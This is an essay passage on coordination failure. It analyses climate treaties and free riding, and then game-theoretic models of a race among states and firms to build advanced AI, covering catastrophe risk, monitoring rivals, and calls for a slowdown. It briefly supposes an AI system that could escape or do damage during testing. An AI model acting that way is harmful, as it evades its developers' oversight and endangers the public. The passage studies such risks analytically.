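Free riding means enjoying a benefit that others pay for. Suppose each of ten identical countries can make one large emissions cut that costs it 10 and is worth 4 to every country, including itself. A country loses 6 by cutting, whatever the others do. If all ten cut, each gains 40 − 10 = 30, and if none does, each gains nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so it is a coordination failure only in the broad sense.

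No authority can make a sovereign country sign a climate treaty or stay in it, whereas a government can fine a fishing crew. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett therefore asked what self-enforcing treaties could achieve, meaning treaties that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Kolstad (2014) places this work at the start of a body of theory that has mostly been pessimistic about overcoming free riding.

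The example of the ten countries shows why. Suppose the members of a treaty do whatever is best for them as a group. With two members, each would get 8 from the two cuts but its own cut would cost 10, so neither cuts. With three members, each gets 12 − 10 = 2. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop cutting and the leaver drops from 2 to 0, so all three stay. A fourth country gets 12 by staying out and would get only 16 − 10 = 6 by joining. The treaty therefore stops at three members, and the ten countries together gain 90 instead of the 300 they would gain if all of them cut. They may not even agree on which three should join, since each would rather be one of the seven outsiders.

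All ten countries could sign a treaty under which everyone stops cutting emissions if anyone leaves. The threat would work if countries believed it, but they have little reason to. Once one country has left, the other nine each get 26 if they carry on and nothing if they stop. The boat owners' threat to overfish permanently if anyone makes a single extra trip has the same weakness.

Penalties on non-members can work better. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) gives the example of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. Suppose a climate treaty requires its members to cut emissions and to stop trading with non-members, and a country loses 1 for each trading partner it loses. If eight other countries have joined, a country loses 8 by staying out. By joining, it loses 6 on its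 cut and 1 on trade with the last outsider, so it joins. If only seven have joined, it loses 7 by staying out and 8 by joining, so it stays out. The trade penalties turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which universal membership and no membership are both equilibria.

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) concludes that linking trade to the supply of a global public good produces at best a coordination game in which players cannot rely on reaching the better equilibrium. In laboratory tests, the link could help or hurt, depending on the relative gains from trade and from the public good.

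### Disaster at a known point

The ten countries above face damage that grows smoothly with emissions. Some damage may instead come suddenly, for example if an ice sheet starts to collapse irreversibly once warming passes a certain point. If countries know where that point is, and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs, Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe", because any country that falls short of its share brings the disaster on itself as well as on everyone else.

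Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea in their 2012 paper with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. The chips stood for emission cuts. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15.

| What the players do | What each ends up with |
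|---|---|
| Nobody buys chips | €16.00 |
| Everyone buys the ten cheap chips | €20.00 |
| Everyone buys 15 chips | €32.50 |
| Nine buy 15 and one buys none | €16.75 for the nine, €22.75 for the one |

A player who expects the others to buy 15 chips each loses €9.75 by buying none. Everyone buying 15 chips is therefore an equilibrium. Everyone buying none is also an equilibrium, because no player can reach 150 alone. Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but none were binding.

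Eight of the ten groups that knew all this avoided disaster. In each of the other two, a single player bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. Another ten groups knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten avoided disaster. Groups of about this size usually fail at the minimum-effort game when the players can't talk, so the pledges probably helped a good deal.

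The experimenters then told other groups only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. A spinning wheel would set the threshold after everyone had bought their chips. None of these ten groups avoided disaster, and nine bought too few chips to have any chance. Ten more groups, who knew neither the threshold nor the exact loss, did no better.

The value of a single chip has changed. Between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Adding the usual €0.05 brings each player's gain to €0.20. Together the ten players gain €2 from a chip that costs €1, so as a group they should buy all 200. But the buyer pays €1 and gets back €0.20, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, although the disaster is as bad as before and the expected threshold is the same.

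Players' proposals and pledges also changed when the threshold was uncertain. On average, they proposed a group total of 166 chips, pledged about 158 between them and bought 77. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, in which governments endorsed a limit of 2 °C of warming and then pledged cuts too small to meet it.

### How much uncertainty cooperation can survive

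If uncertainty over the threshold causes cooperation to collapse, better climate science might restore it. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2014) examines how much better the science would have to be. It keeps the payoffs the same and changes only the width of the range of possible thresholds.

Suppose the range is w chips wide. An expensive chip then lowers the chance of disaster by 1/w, which is worth 15/w to the buyer on top of the usual €0.05. Buying it pays for itself if

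15/w + 0.05 ≥ 1, that is, w ≤ 15.8.

Cooperation should therefore survive a range of 10 chips and fail at 20.

| Threshold | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain, the other 6 with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None, though one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

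The break occurs where the theory predicts, which is impressive given how little the instructions changed. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably describe the same groups and shouldn't count as a replication.

According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks uncertainty about the real threshold would have to fall to nearly zero, and that it cannot. The first claim is harder to accept than the second, because the range of uncertainty that countries could tolerate depends on how bad the disaster would be for each of them and what it would cost to prevent. The dividing line of 15.8 chips is the loss from disaster divided by the net cost of an expensive chip (15/0.95). If disaster had cost each player €100 instead of €15, the line would have been about 105 chips, and buying 200 chips between them would have been an equilibrium even with a threshold anywhere from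 100 to 200. Barrett and Dannenberg say that estimating such conditions for the real climate needs further research. They cite one estimate that the polar ice sheets have a tipping point somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. That range is very wide, but nobody can tell from its width alone which side of the line it falls on.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* notes that players in such experiments cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

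The experiment also made the burden easy to divide. Ten identical players needed to buy 150 chips between them, so 15 each was the obvious split, and more than half of those who knew the threshold bought exactly that. Countries differ in wealth, past emissions and how much coal they own. They have argued for decades about what a fair share is, and knowing the exact threshold would not end that argument.

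### Winners and losers inside a country

This section has so far treated each country as a single player with a single payoff. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger say they think this misses most of the politics. They reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with people close to policy, and found the evidence for free riding weak, given how influential the theory is. They argue that conflict between winners and losers within each country explains what governments do.

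If governments fear that others will free ride, they should make their own policies depend on what others do, and they should do little until a treaty restrains free riders. Aklin and Mildenberger test both predictions and find support for neither.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, reply that standard models of free riding don't make these predictions, so the tests are not evidence for or against those models. They have a point. Suppose each of ten countries can make a series of cuts that cost 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and each cut is worth 4 to every country. A selfish government makes the first two and stops. It does this without a treaty, and would do the same whether the other nine countries made twenty cuts or none. It is still free riding, because each cut is worth 40 to the ten countries together, so they would gain from every cut that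 costs less than 40, which means the first twenty.

But if free riding is compatible with both action and inaction, and with governments that ignore one another, as this defence holds, then a government's failure to do enough is poor evidence of free riding. Aklin and Mildenberger replied to the comment in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, and they seem to be right about who has to produce the evidence.

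Some cuts could help distinguish the two accounts. In the last example, the second cut costs a country 3 and brings it 4, so it is worth making even if no other country acts. If the government doesn't make it, free riding cannot be the reason, but opposition from a mining company that would lose its business might be. The third cut costs 5, so even a government that served its whole population perfectly and faced no coal lobby would leave it undone unless other countries did something in return. Both accounts can therefore be true of the same country, for different cuts. As clean energy gets cheaper, more cuts become worth making alone, and free riding explains less of what remains undone.

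### How countries respond to one another

*Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick, 2025) found that countries tend to do more about climate change after other countries do more. It used records of climate laws in 199 countries and the European Union from 1990 to 2024, and two indexes of how strict national policies are. When other countries passed more laws in one year, a country was more likely to pass one in the next. When the average strictness of other countries' policies was a point higher, a country's own was about 0.85 points higher the following year, after allowing for its own trend. Many models of free riding predict the opposite because they assume that each further cut in emissions is worth less than the last, while the simplest models predict no response.

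Melnick also examined two American elections. If countries free ride in this way, other countries should have done more to compensate after Donald Trump, who had campaigned on leaving the Paris Agreement, won in 2016, and less after Joe Biden won in 2020. There was no clear change after Trump's win, and after Biden's the chance that a country passed a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points.

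These are correlations, as Melnick says himself, and cheaper solar panels could have led many governments to act at once without any of them responding to the others. The estimate for 2020 draws on more than four years of data on either side of the election, a period that includes the pandemic, but the estimate holds up when he allows for the effects of particular months. The law records also include laws on adapting to a warmer climate, which don't reduce emissions.

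Free riding still has a role in Melnick's model. A country that sees another adopt a costly policy is tempted to let that country do the work, but it also learns that the other government expects green investment to pay off. When this lesson outweighs the temptation, policies spread. He also notes that conflict inside countries is compatible with free riding between them.

Houser, Larsen and Greenstone compare pledges instead of laws in *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* They calculate that other countries have pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 tonnes of cuts for every tonne the United States has pledged, and they take this as a sign that American policy can lead other countries to make pledges. The ratio alone doesn't show that, because those countries might have pledged as much anyway. Pledges are also easy to make without keeping them, as the players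 in Magdeburg showed when the threshold was uncertain.

Public opinion only partly fits the free-riding account. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2013) surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries. They found little support for cutting emissions only if others do, but they did find support for sanctions against countries that pollute, the kind of enforcement needed under Barrett's theory.

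The strongest evidence for the third account may be how opponents of climate action behave. Legal Planet's *Our Mental Models of Climate Change* (2015) points out that the strongest opponents have opposed other people's cuts as well as their own. A free rider would welcome cuts by others, but a company that sells coal abroad would not, because its customers would stop buying.

### Paying the losers

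In a hypothetical country of 100 people, five own coal mines. Closing the mines would cost each owner 20 and bring each of the other 95 people a benefit of 2, so the total benefit of 190 would exceed the total cost of 100. Neither definition of coordination failure covers this case, because both require an alternative that is better for everyone, and the five owners are better off with their mines open.

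The owners may well win. Each has 20 at stake and good reason to hire a lobbyist, while a citizen who stands to gain 2 will probably leave the campaigning to somebody else. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* describes fossil fuel producers similarly, as a group that bears concentrated costs and lobbies to prevent policy or passes the costs on to consumers. Free riding is therefore also a problem within the country, among the policy's supporters. If the 95 overcame it, they could defeat the owners, but they would still impose a loss on them.

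The winners could, however, compensate the owners. If each of the 95 contributes 1.10, they raise 104.50, or 20.90 for each owner, and all 100 people end up 0.90 better off than before. Economists call a change a potential Pareto improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in this way, whether or not they do. Keeping the mines open is worse for everyone than the available alternative of closing them and paying the owners, so the broad definition applies again.

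The arithmetic works, and governments do sometimes buy out industries, but it leaves out several things that could prevent a deal. Only the owners know what their mines are worth to them, and they have reason to exaggerate. If they can block the policy, they may hold out for most of the 190. The mines would close now, but the payments might have to continue for twenty years. A later parliament could cancel them, after the owners had lost the business that gave them political influence. An owner who foresees this may refuse an offer that would leave everyone better off if all sides kept to it. Miners and shopkeepers in mining towns lose too, and a fund that pays only the owners wouldn't compensate them.

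The people who would have to pay may object on principle to rewarding others for having polluted. Many of those who would benefit most are not yet born. A government can borrow the money and leave future generations to repay it in a less damaged world, but today's voters would have to accept taking on debt to pay mine owners.

Compensation between countries is also open to free riding. In *International Climate Games*, Cramton and Stoft propose a target for the global price of carbon, with payments from a Green Fund to reward countries that adopt it, and work out the equilibrium for three countries resembling the United States, China and India. Such a fund could make an agreement worthwhile for a poorer country that would otherwise lose from it. But each donor would rather that other donors paid, unless the fund's rules make it worthwhile for that donor to contribute.

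The answers to the three questions therefore depend on which account is right, and on whether someone pays.

| | Alternative everyone prefers? | Each complies if all expect it? | Correct beliefs enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free riding between countries | Yes | No | No |
| Threshold that everyone knows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Threshold too uncertain to deter | Yes | No | No, but learning where it lies would change the second answer |
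| Mine owners without compensation | No | Does not arise | No |
| Mine owners with compensation | Yes | Only if they trust the payments to continue | No |

A defender of the broad definition could say that possible compensation is enough, and that the failure to agree on it is itself the coordination failure. Climate inaction would then count, but so would almost any policy whose losers lose more than its winners gain. For example, a tariff that earns one steel company 10 million and costs its customers 15 million would count, because the customers could in principle pay the company to give it up. The term would also no longer mean that everyone is worse off, since it would cover climate inaction even though the mine owners are doing well under it.

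## The race to build advanced AI: which game it is

A country that cuts its emissions alone pays for the cuts. A common argument is that a country or company that slows its AI work alone loses far more, because it hands the lead to a rival. Each side should therefore develop AI as fast as it can whatever the others do, although all would be safer if everyone slowed down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

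On this argument, racing is each competitor's best choice whatever the others do. That makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which an agreement to slow down needs enforcement. If the race were a stag hunt, the agreement would need only enough trust among the competitors.

An early formal model, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, gives some support to the pessimists. Teams in the model skimp on safety because safety work slows them down and each wants to finish first. Roussel and colleagues add that the teams become more likely to cause a catastrophe if they know too much about one another's progress. But the 2016 model caps the harm from a catastrophe at the value of winning. Anyone who thinks advanced AI could kill everybody would reject that cap, and removing it can change which game the rivals are playing.

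### From arms race to stag hunt

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay on the AI Impacts website, Grace (2022) starts with an ordinary arms race, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each own 10 units. Building weapons uses up 1 unit, and a player who has more weapons takes everything the other has. If only one builds, the builder gains 9 and the other loses 10. If both build, each loses 1.

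Now suppose the players are building AI, and that if anyone builds it, there is a 50 per cent chance that it destroys everything both players own. If it doesn't, the outcomes are the same as in the arms race. A player who builds alone has an even chance of gaining 9 or losing 11, for an average of −1. Grace calls this the "safety-or-suicide race".

| | Other refrains | Other builds |
|---|---|---|
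| Refrain | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| Build | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A player now does better to refrain if it expects the other to refrain (0 rather than −1) and to build if it expects the other to build (−6 rather than −10), so the game is a stag hunt. It is still dangerous, because a player should refrain only if it thinks the probability that the other will refrain is at least 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent.

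The result depends on the assumed 50 per cent chance of destruction. With the other payoffs unchanged, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if that chance is below 45 per cent and a stag hunt if it is between 45 and 90 per cent. Above 90 per cent, refraining is best even for a player who is certain that the other will build, since building would lower that player's payoff by 1 and almost never save anything. Grace compares building in the face of such an obvious danger to eating sand, which the whole world avoids without a treaty. Only someone with unusual values or a mistaken view of the danger would build, so good information might be enough to prevent it.

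Grace says that she made up these numbers, and that human extinction is not actually ten times as bad as the cost of building AI. Her example still shows, as she intends, that a race to build AI need not be an arms race.

### Where the game changes

The same reasoning works without particular payoffs. Let W be the value of winning the race, and suppose that losing it is as bad as winning is good. Let q be the chance of a catastrophe if anyone builds, and let the catastrophe be D times as bad as winning is good. If both sides build, each is equally likely to win. The expected payoffs are then:

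- 0 for each side if neither builds
- (1 − q)W − qDW for a side that builds alone
- −(1 − q)W − qDW for a side that refrains while the other builds
- −qDW for each side if both build, because the chances of winning and losing cancel out

If the rival builds, building is always better than refraining, by (1 − q)W. If the rival refrains, building is better only if (1 − q)W is greater than qDW, which means that

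q < 1/(1 + D).

The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of catastrophe is below a certain threshold, and a stag hunt if it is above it. The threshold is 10 per cent if a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad, and 50 per cent if it is only as bad as winning is good.

Even when the race is a stag hunt, an agreement is not easy to reach. A side should refrain only if it thinks the chance that its rival will refrain is at least (1 − q)/(qD). When D is 9, this minimum chance takes the following values.

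| Chance of catastrophe | How sure a side must be that its rival will refrain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |

Two governments that both put the risk at 12 per cent would want to keep an agreement not to build advanced AI, but a slight suspicion that the other was cheating would be enough to end it. If both put the risk at 20 per cent, they could keep the agreement despite a good deal of doubt about whether the other was complying.

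One assumption behind the formula is that refraining has no downside, although a delay also postpones new medicines and other benefits. Another is that the first side to build AI wins permanently, and that neither side can see what the other is doing and respond. The assumption that losing is as bad as winning is good does not affect the 10 per cent figure, because a side that builds alone cannot lose, but it does matter at very low risks. If losing is only half as bad as winning is good, and D is 9, both sides are better off if they both race than if they both refrain whenever the risk is below about 2.7 per cent, so the game is a deadlock.

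Both sides must also agree on the odds of catastrophe. Suppose D is 9 and one government puts the chance at 5 per cent while the other puts it at 20 per cent. The first will build whatever the other does. The second would have kept an agreement, but it will build too if it realises that the first will.

The most doubtful assumption may be that two builders are no more likely to cause a catastrophe than one, since a government with no rival could take its time. Suppose D is still 9, but the risk is 5 per cent if one side builds alone and 20 per cent if both race. A side that refrains while the other builds then gets −1.4W, and one that joins the race gets −1.8W. The game is now chicken, because each side most wants to build alone but would rather let the other win than race against it.

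Grace reaches a similar conclusion with a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one of her examples, the rival puts everything into speed. The other side should still put everything into safety, even though it then has no chance of finishing first, because half of its safety work also benefits the rival's AI, and making the eventual winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning. She doubts the models are very good, but they undermine the claim that a country must race because its rival is racing.

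### When only the laggard wants to race

Some writers, including Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman in 2025, have argued that the AI race is a "trust dilemma", a name for the stag hunt that emphasizes whether rivals can trust each other. As Roussel and colleagues summarize Katzke and Futerman's argument, a race makes both war between great powers and loss of control over AI more likely, so restraint by all sides is the only sound strategy for rational states. That conclusion is too strong for a stag hunt, in which a state that expects its rival to race is right to race as well.

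Roussel and colleagues built a model that includes both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma. In the model, two states are trying to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at virtually all economically relevant tasks. One state, the frontrunner, may be ahead of the other, the laggard. Each state either races or pauses. A state that pauses puts safety first but can still win. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that hurts both.

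A safe win is worth 1, and in the harshest version of the model a safe loss is worth 0. The answer then depends mainly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with a safe win, and on how far ahead the frontrunner is. There are four regions:

- In "Preemption", both states race, and this is the only equilibrium.
- In "Trust", both racing and both pausing are equilibria.
- In "Safe Harmony", both states pause.
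- In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

If the states are equally capable, the paper's formulas put them in Preemption when a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and in Trust when it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad. Above that, each state would pause even if the other raced. These figures apply when a small lead in capability usually decides the race. If luck matters twice as much, a state gains less by cutting corners, and the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. They also fall if the loser gets some of the benefits.

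A game between identical players has no counterpart to subversion. Suppose the frontrunner has a 90 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The expected payoffs are below, with the frontrunner's first.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner pauses | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.57, 0.18 |
| Frontrunner races | 0.54, −0.27 | 0.46, −0.21 |

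The frontrunner does better by pausing, whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and has little to gain from the risk of racing. The laggard does better by racing whether or not the frontrunner pauses. If the frontrunner does pause, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent.

This outcome is dangerous, but it is not a coordination failure in either sense. The frontrunner would gain if both paused, but the laggard would drop from 0.18 to 0.10, and no other outcome in the table is better for both. The two states have a distributive conflict. A joint pause would bring the frontrunner an extra 0.33, more than enough to compensate the laggard for its loss of 0.08. But, like the mine owners, the laggard would have to trust a promise of later payment.

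Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Their algebra supports this but gives little indication of how often it is true. They chose the 15 per cent risk after looking at surveys of experts, and they treat each state as making a single choice between two options. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

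### Firms that can watch one another

Developers can change speed from month to month and can see at least some of what their rivals are doing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) presents a model that allows for both, in which two firms each choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed.

A firm's capability is the total of all its development so far, and the frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can cope with. It rises at a steady rate, more slowly than the capability of a firm developing at full speed. Disaster can strike at any time while the frontier is above the threshold, but not otherwise. It would end both firms' profits for good, even if only one of them had crossed the threshold. Racing means developing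 at full speed, and pacing means keeping the frontier level with the threshold.

A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls, by a smaller amount, with its rival's. Suppose a year of full-speed development by one firm raises its own profit by 30 per cent and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent, and the safety threshold rises at half that speed. Each firm's profit then grows by 20 per cent a year if both race and by 10 per cent if both pace themselves to the threshold. Pacing costs each firm 10 percentage points of profit growth but avoids the risk of disaster.

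The next table shows what each firm's future profits are worth at the outset, in multiples of its current yearly profit, if the firms start at the threshold and discount the future at 25 per cent a year. It assumes the risk is the same however far the frontier is above the threshold, although in the full model the risk can grow with that distance.

| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | Equilibria |
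|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0 | 6.7 | Racing; lasting joint pacing is impossible |
| 12% | 5.9 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% | 4.0 | 6.7 | Pacing; racing at all times is not an equilibrium |

The first boundary is a yearly risk of 10 per cent, which equals the growth that both firms give up by pacing. The second is 15 per cent. A firm with a small lead over a rival that always races loses 15 points of growth a year by slowing to a safe pace, but it keeps the frontier at the threshold and avoids the risk while its lead lasts. If the risk is above 15 per cent, slowing is worthwhile even though the rival is catching up, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

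The first row is a deadlock between the two firms, not a prisoner's dilemma, even though they race towards a disaster that would ruin both. Each firm's prospects are worth 10.0 if both race and 6.7 if both pace, so they would choose to race even if they could sign a binding agreement to pace. Fudenberg and Koh's proof shows that the game is always a deadlock in this region. Whatever its rival does, a firm that races gets at least as much as it would if both raced, because a slower rival only helps it. Joint pacing therefore breaks down from the start only when the firms prefer joint racing.

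For everybody else, the first row may be the worst of the three. A risk of 5 per cent a year adds up to a 39 per cent chance of disaster within ten years, and the firms accept it because they count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the wider damage would be more willing to pace. But because the firms lose by pacing, the conflict is between them and the public. A regulator might therefore help by fining the two firms for crossing the threshold, but bringing them together to build trust would achieve nothing.

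The second row is a stag hunt in which the players can watch each other. Both firms prefer pacing, and neither gains by speeding up if its rival will see this at once and do the same. But a firm cannot bring about joint pacing just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that slows down while its rival races on ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start.

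Firms can also miss the chance to pace. If they are already above the threshold, a pause leaves them exposed to the risk until safety catches up, while their profits do not grow. At a yearly risk of 12 per cent, two firms that are level would rather keep racing than pause if safety needed more than about seven months to catch up.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing more attractive. If the threshold rises at 80 per cent of full speed instead of 50, the two boundaries fall from 10 and 15 per cent to 4 and 6 per cent, so a 5 per cent risk moves from the first row's situation to the second's. If the risk grows as the frontier pulls away from the threshold, the greatest danger comes late, so firms that care more about the distant future are also more willing to pace.

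### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's newest systems stay hidden until it deploys them, after a fixed delay. A firm that has agreed to pace can now develop at full speed in secret. By the time its rival finds out and starts to race, the cheating firm has a lead that the rival cannot close.

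If the firms that face a 12 per cent yearly risk could see each other's work at once, cheating would be worth 5.9 and pacing 6.7. With a five-year delay, cheating would be worth about 7.0, so both would cheat, although both would still prefer joint pacing. The delay turns a stag hunt into a cooperation problem. Pacing survives in this example if the delay is no longer than about 3.2 years. If the yearly risk is 10.5 per cent, just above the first boundary, the limit is about eight months.

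An outside evaluator with access to a firm's internal work could shorten the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A shorter delay can make pacing possible but doesn't ensure it, because joint racing is still an equilibrium however short the delay is. Below the first boundary, a shorter delay has no effect because the firms don't want to pace. Above the second boundary, pacing can last however long the delay is.

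In the version of the model with delays, a system creates no risk until its developer deploys it. That assumption would be wrong for a system that could escape or do damage during testing. If hidden work were dangerous from the start, a developer who cheated would face the risk before earning anything from the work, and secrecy would threaten pacing less than it does in the model.

The model also simplifies by assuming that there are only two firms, that both know how large the risk is, and that progress on safety is fixed, so neither firm can speed it up by spending more on research. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they did not model governments.

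### An AI race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Participants competed in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie.

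Unsafe development put the winner's earnings at risk. A winner who had chosen it in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it in half the rounds had half that chance. The loser faced no such risk. Players also earned a few points each round, and the row player's points are listed first here.

| | Other plays safe | Other plays unsafe |
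|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

A single round is a deadlock, in which both players earn more if both choose unsafe development. Over the whole race, two players who always play safe earn 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 each on average. Two who always play unsafe would earn 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 each if there were no risk. With a maximum risk of m, this falls to 68(1 − m), which is less than 59 once m is above about 13 per cent, so both players would then do better if both played safe.

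If players had to choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma up to a maximum risk of about 51.5 per cent, and a stag hunt from there to about 92 per cent. The group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent would therefore be in a deadlock, and the groups with 60 and 90 per cent would be in stag hunts.

Even when experimenters set every payoff, the classification depends on which strategies the players may use, including whether they can react to each other. Against someone who always plays safe, a player can choose unsafe once, play safe from then on, and win by half a step at very little risk. When Fernández Domingos and Han include strategies that copy the other player's last move, always playing safe is not an equilibrium in any of the three groups. With a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the only equilibrium among the four strategies they compare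 is to start safe and then copy.

The players chose unsafe development about 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and about 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60, but the players did not. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices.

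The opponent's choice in the previous round was a better predictor, and players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. The evidence for fear of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both had played safe, a player's odds of switching to unsafe development were about a quarter lower for each extra step that player was ahead. That estimate is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first choices. After rounds in which a player had chosen unsafe development, the estimates suggest the opposite, that players who were further ahead were more likely to choose it again. The researchers acknowledge that they looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

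The experiment also involved no shared catastrophe, the most important feature of the models above, because a player who took risks endangered only their own earnings. Every player faced a rival, so the results cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game and versions of it with up to five players. Models that chose unsafe development about equally often could respond quite differently to the risk, to their opponents and to being behind. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs, and presenting the same game in a different form could change their choices. These results are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for the people who run AI companies.

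### One race, several classifications

The models disagree because they start from different payoffs, and the answers to the three questions differ accordingly.

| | Alternative everyone prefers? | Each complies if all expect it? | Correct beliefs enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rivals, catastrophe less likely than 1/(1 + D) | Yes | No | No |
| Identical rivals, catastrophe more likely than that | Yes | Yes | No |
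| Building is a bad bet even if the rival builds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Only with compensation | Only if the laggard trusts the promise | No |
| Two firms, low yearly risk | Not among the firms | Does not arise | No |
| Two firms, moderate risk, progress visible | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two firms, moderate risk, progress hidden too long | Yes | No | No |

Choosing a row requires estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, how much the winner would gain and how long rivals can keep their progress secret, none of which is settled. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the simple game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a 10 per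 cent chance of catastrophe, so the researchers' estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

People can also dispute the nine, and better forecasts would not settle the matter, because the number compares two outcomes that people value differently. A government that thought losing control of AI was no worse than losing to its rival would put D at about 1. It would want to build even if its rival had stopped, unless it thought the chance of catastrophe was above 50 per cent.

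## Calls for a joint AI slowdown: fear of rivals or disagreement about risk

A developer may race because it fears its rivals or because it thinks the danger is small enough to accept. Outsiders see the same behavior in both cases. But only a developer that fears its rivals would welcome an agreement to slow down, provided it could trust them to keep it.

### Two views of why developers race

Sharpe (2025) argued in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that humanity could choose not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) until it was confident of doing so safely. He defined AGI as AI that matches the smartest people in essentially every field, works much faster and costs less. He blamed the race to build AGI partly on a coordination problem, in which everyone might privately think it mad to rush but nobody wants to call for caution while the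 others press on.

Matthew Barnett disputed this in a comment on 11 May 2025. He wrote that the people building AI would die in an extinction like everyone else, so they can't push the harm onto outsiders as a factory does when it dumps waste in a river. The winner also wouldn't keep the main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, to itself. Companies such as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also hold billions of dollars in shares that a catastrophe would make worthless. Each developer therefore already weighs much of what society would. If developers seem to race anyway, Barnett thinks the reason is "epistemic, not game-theoretic", meaning that they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much growth is worth, and each chooses the pace that suits its own estimates.

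### One planner and no rivals

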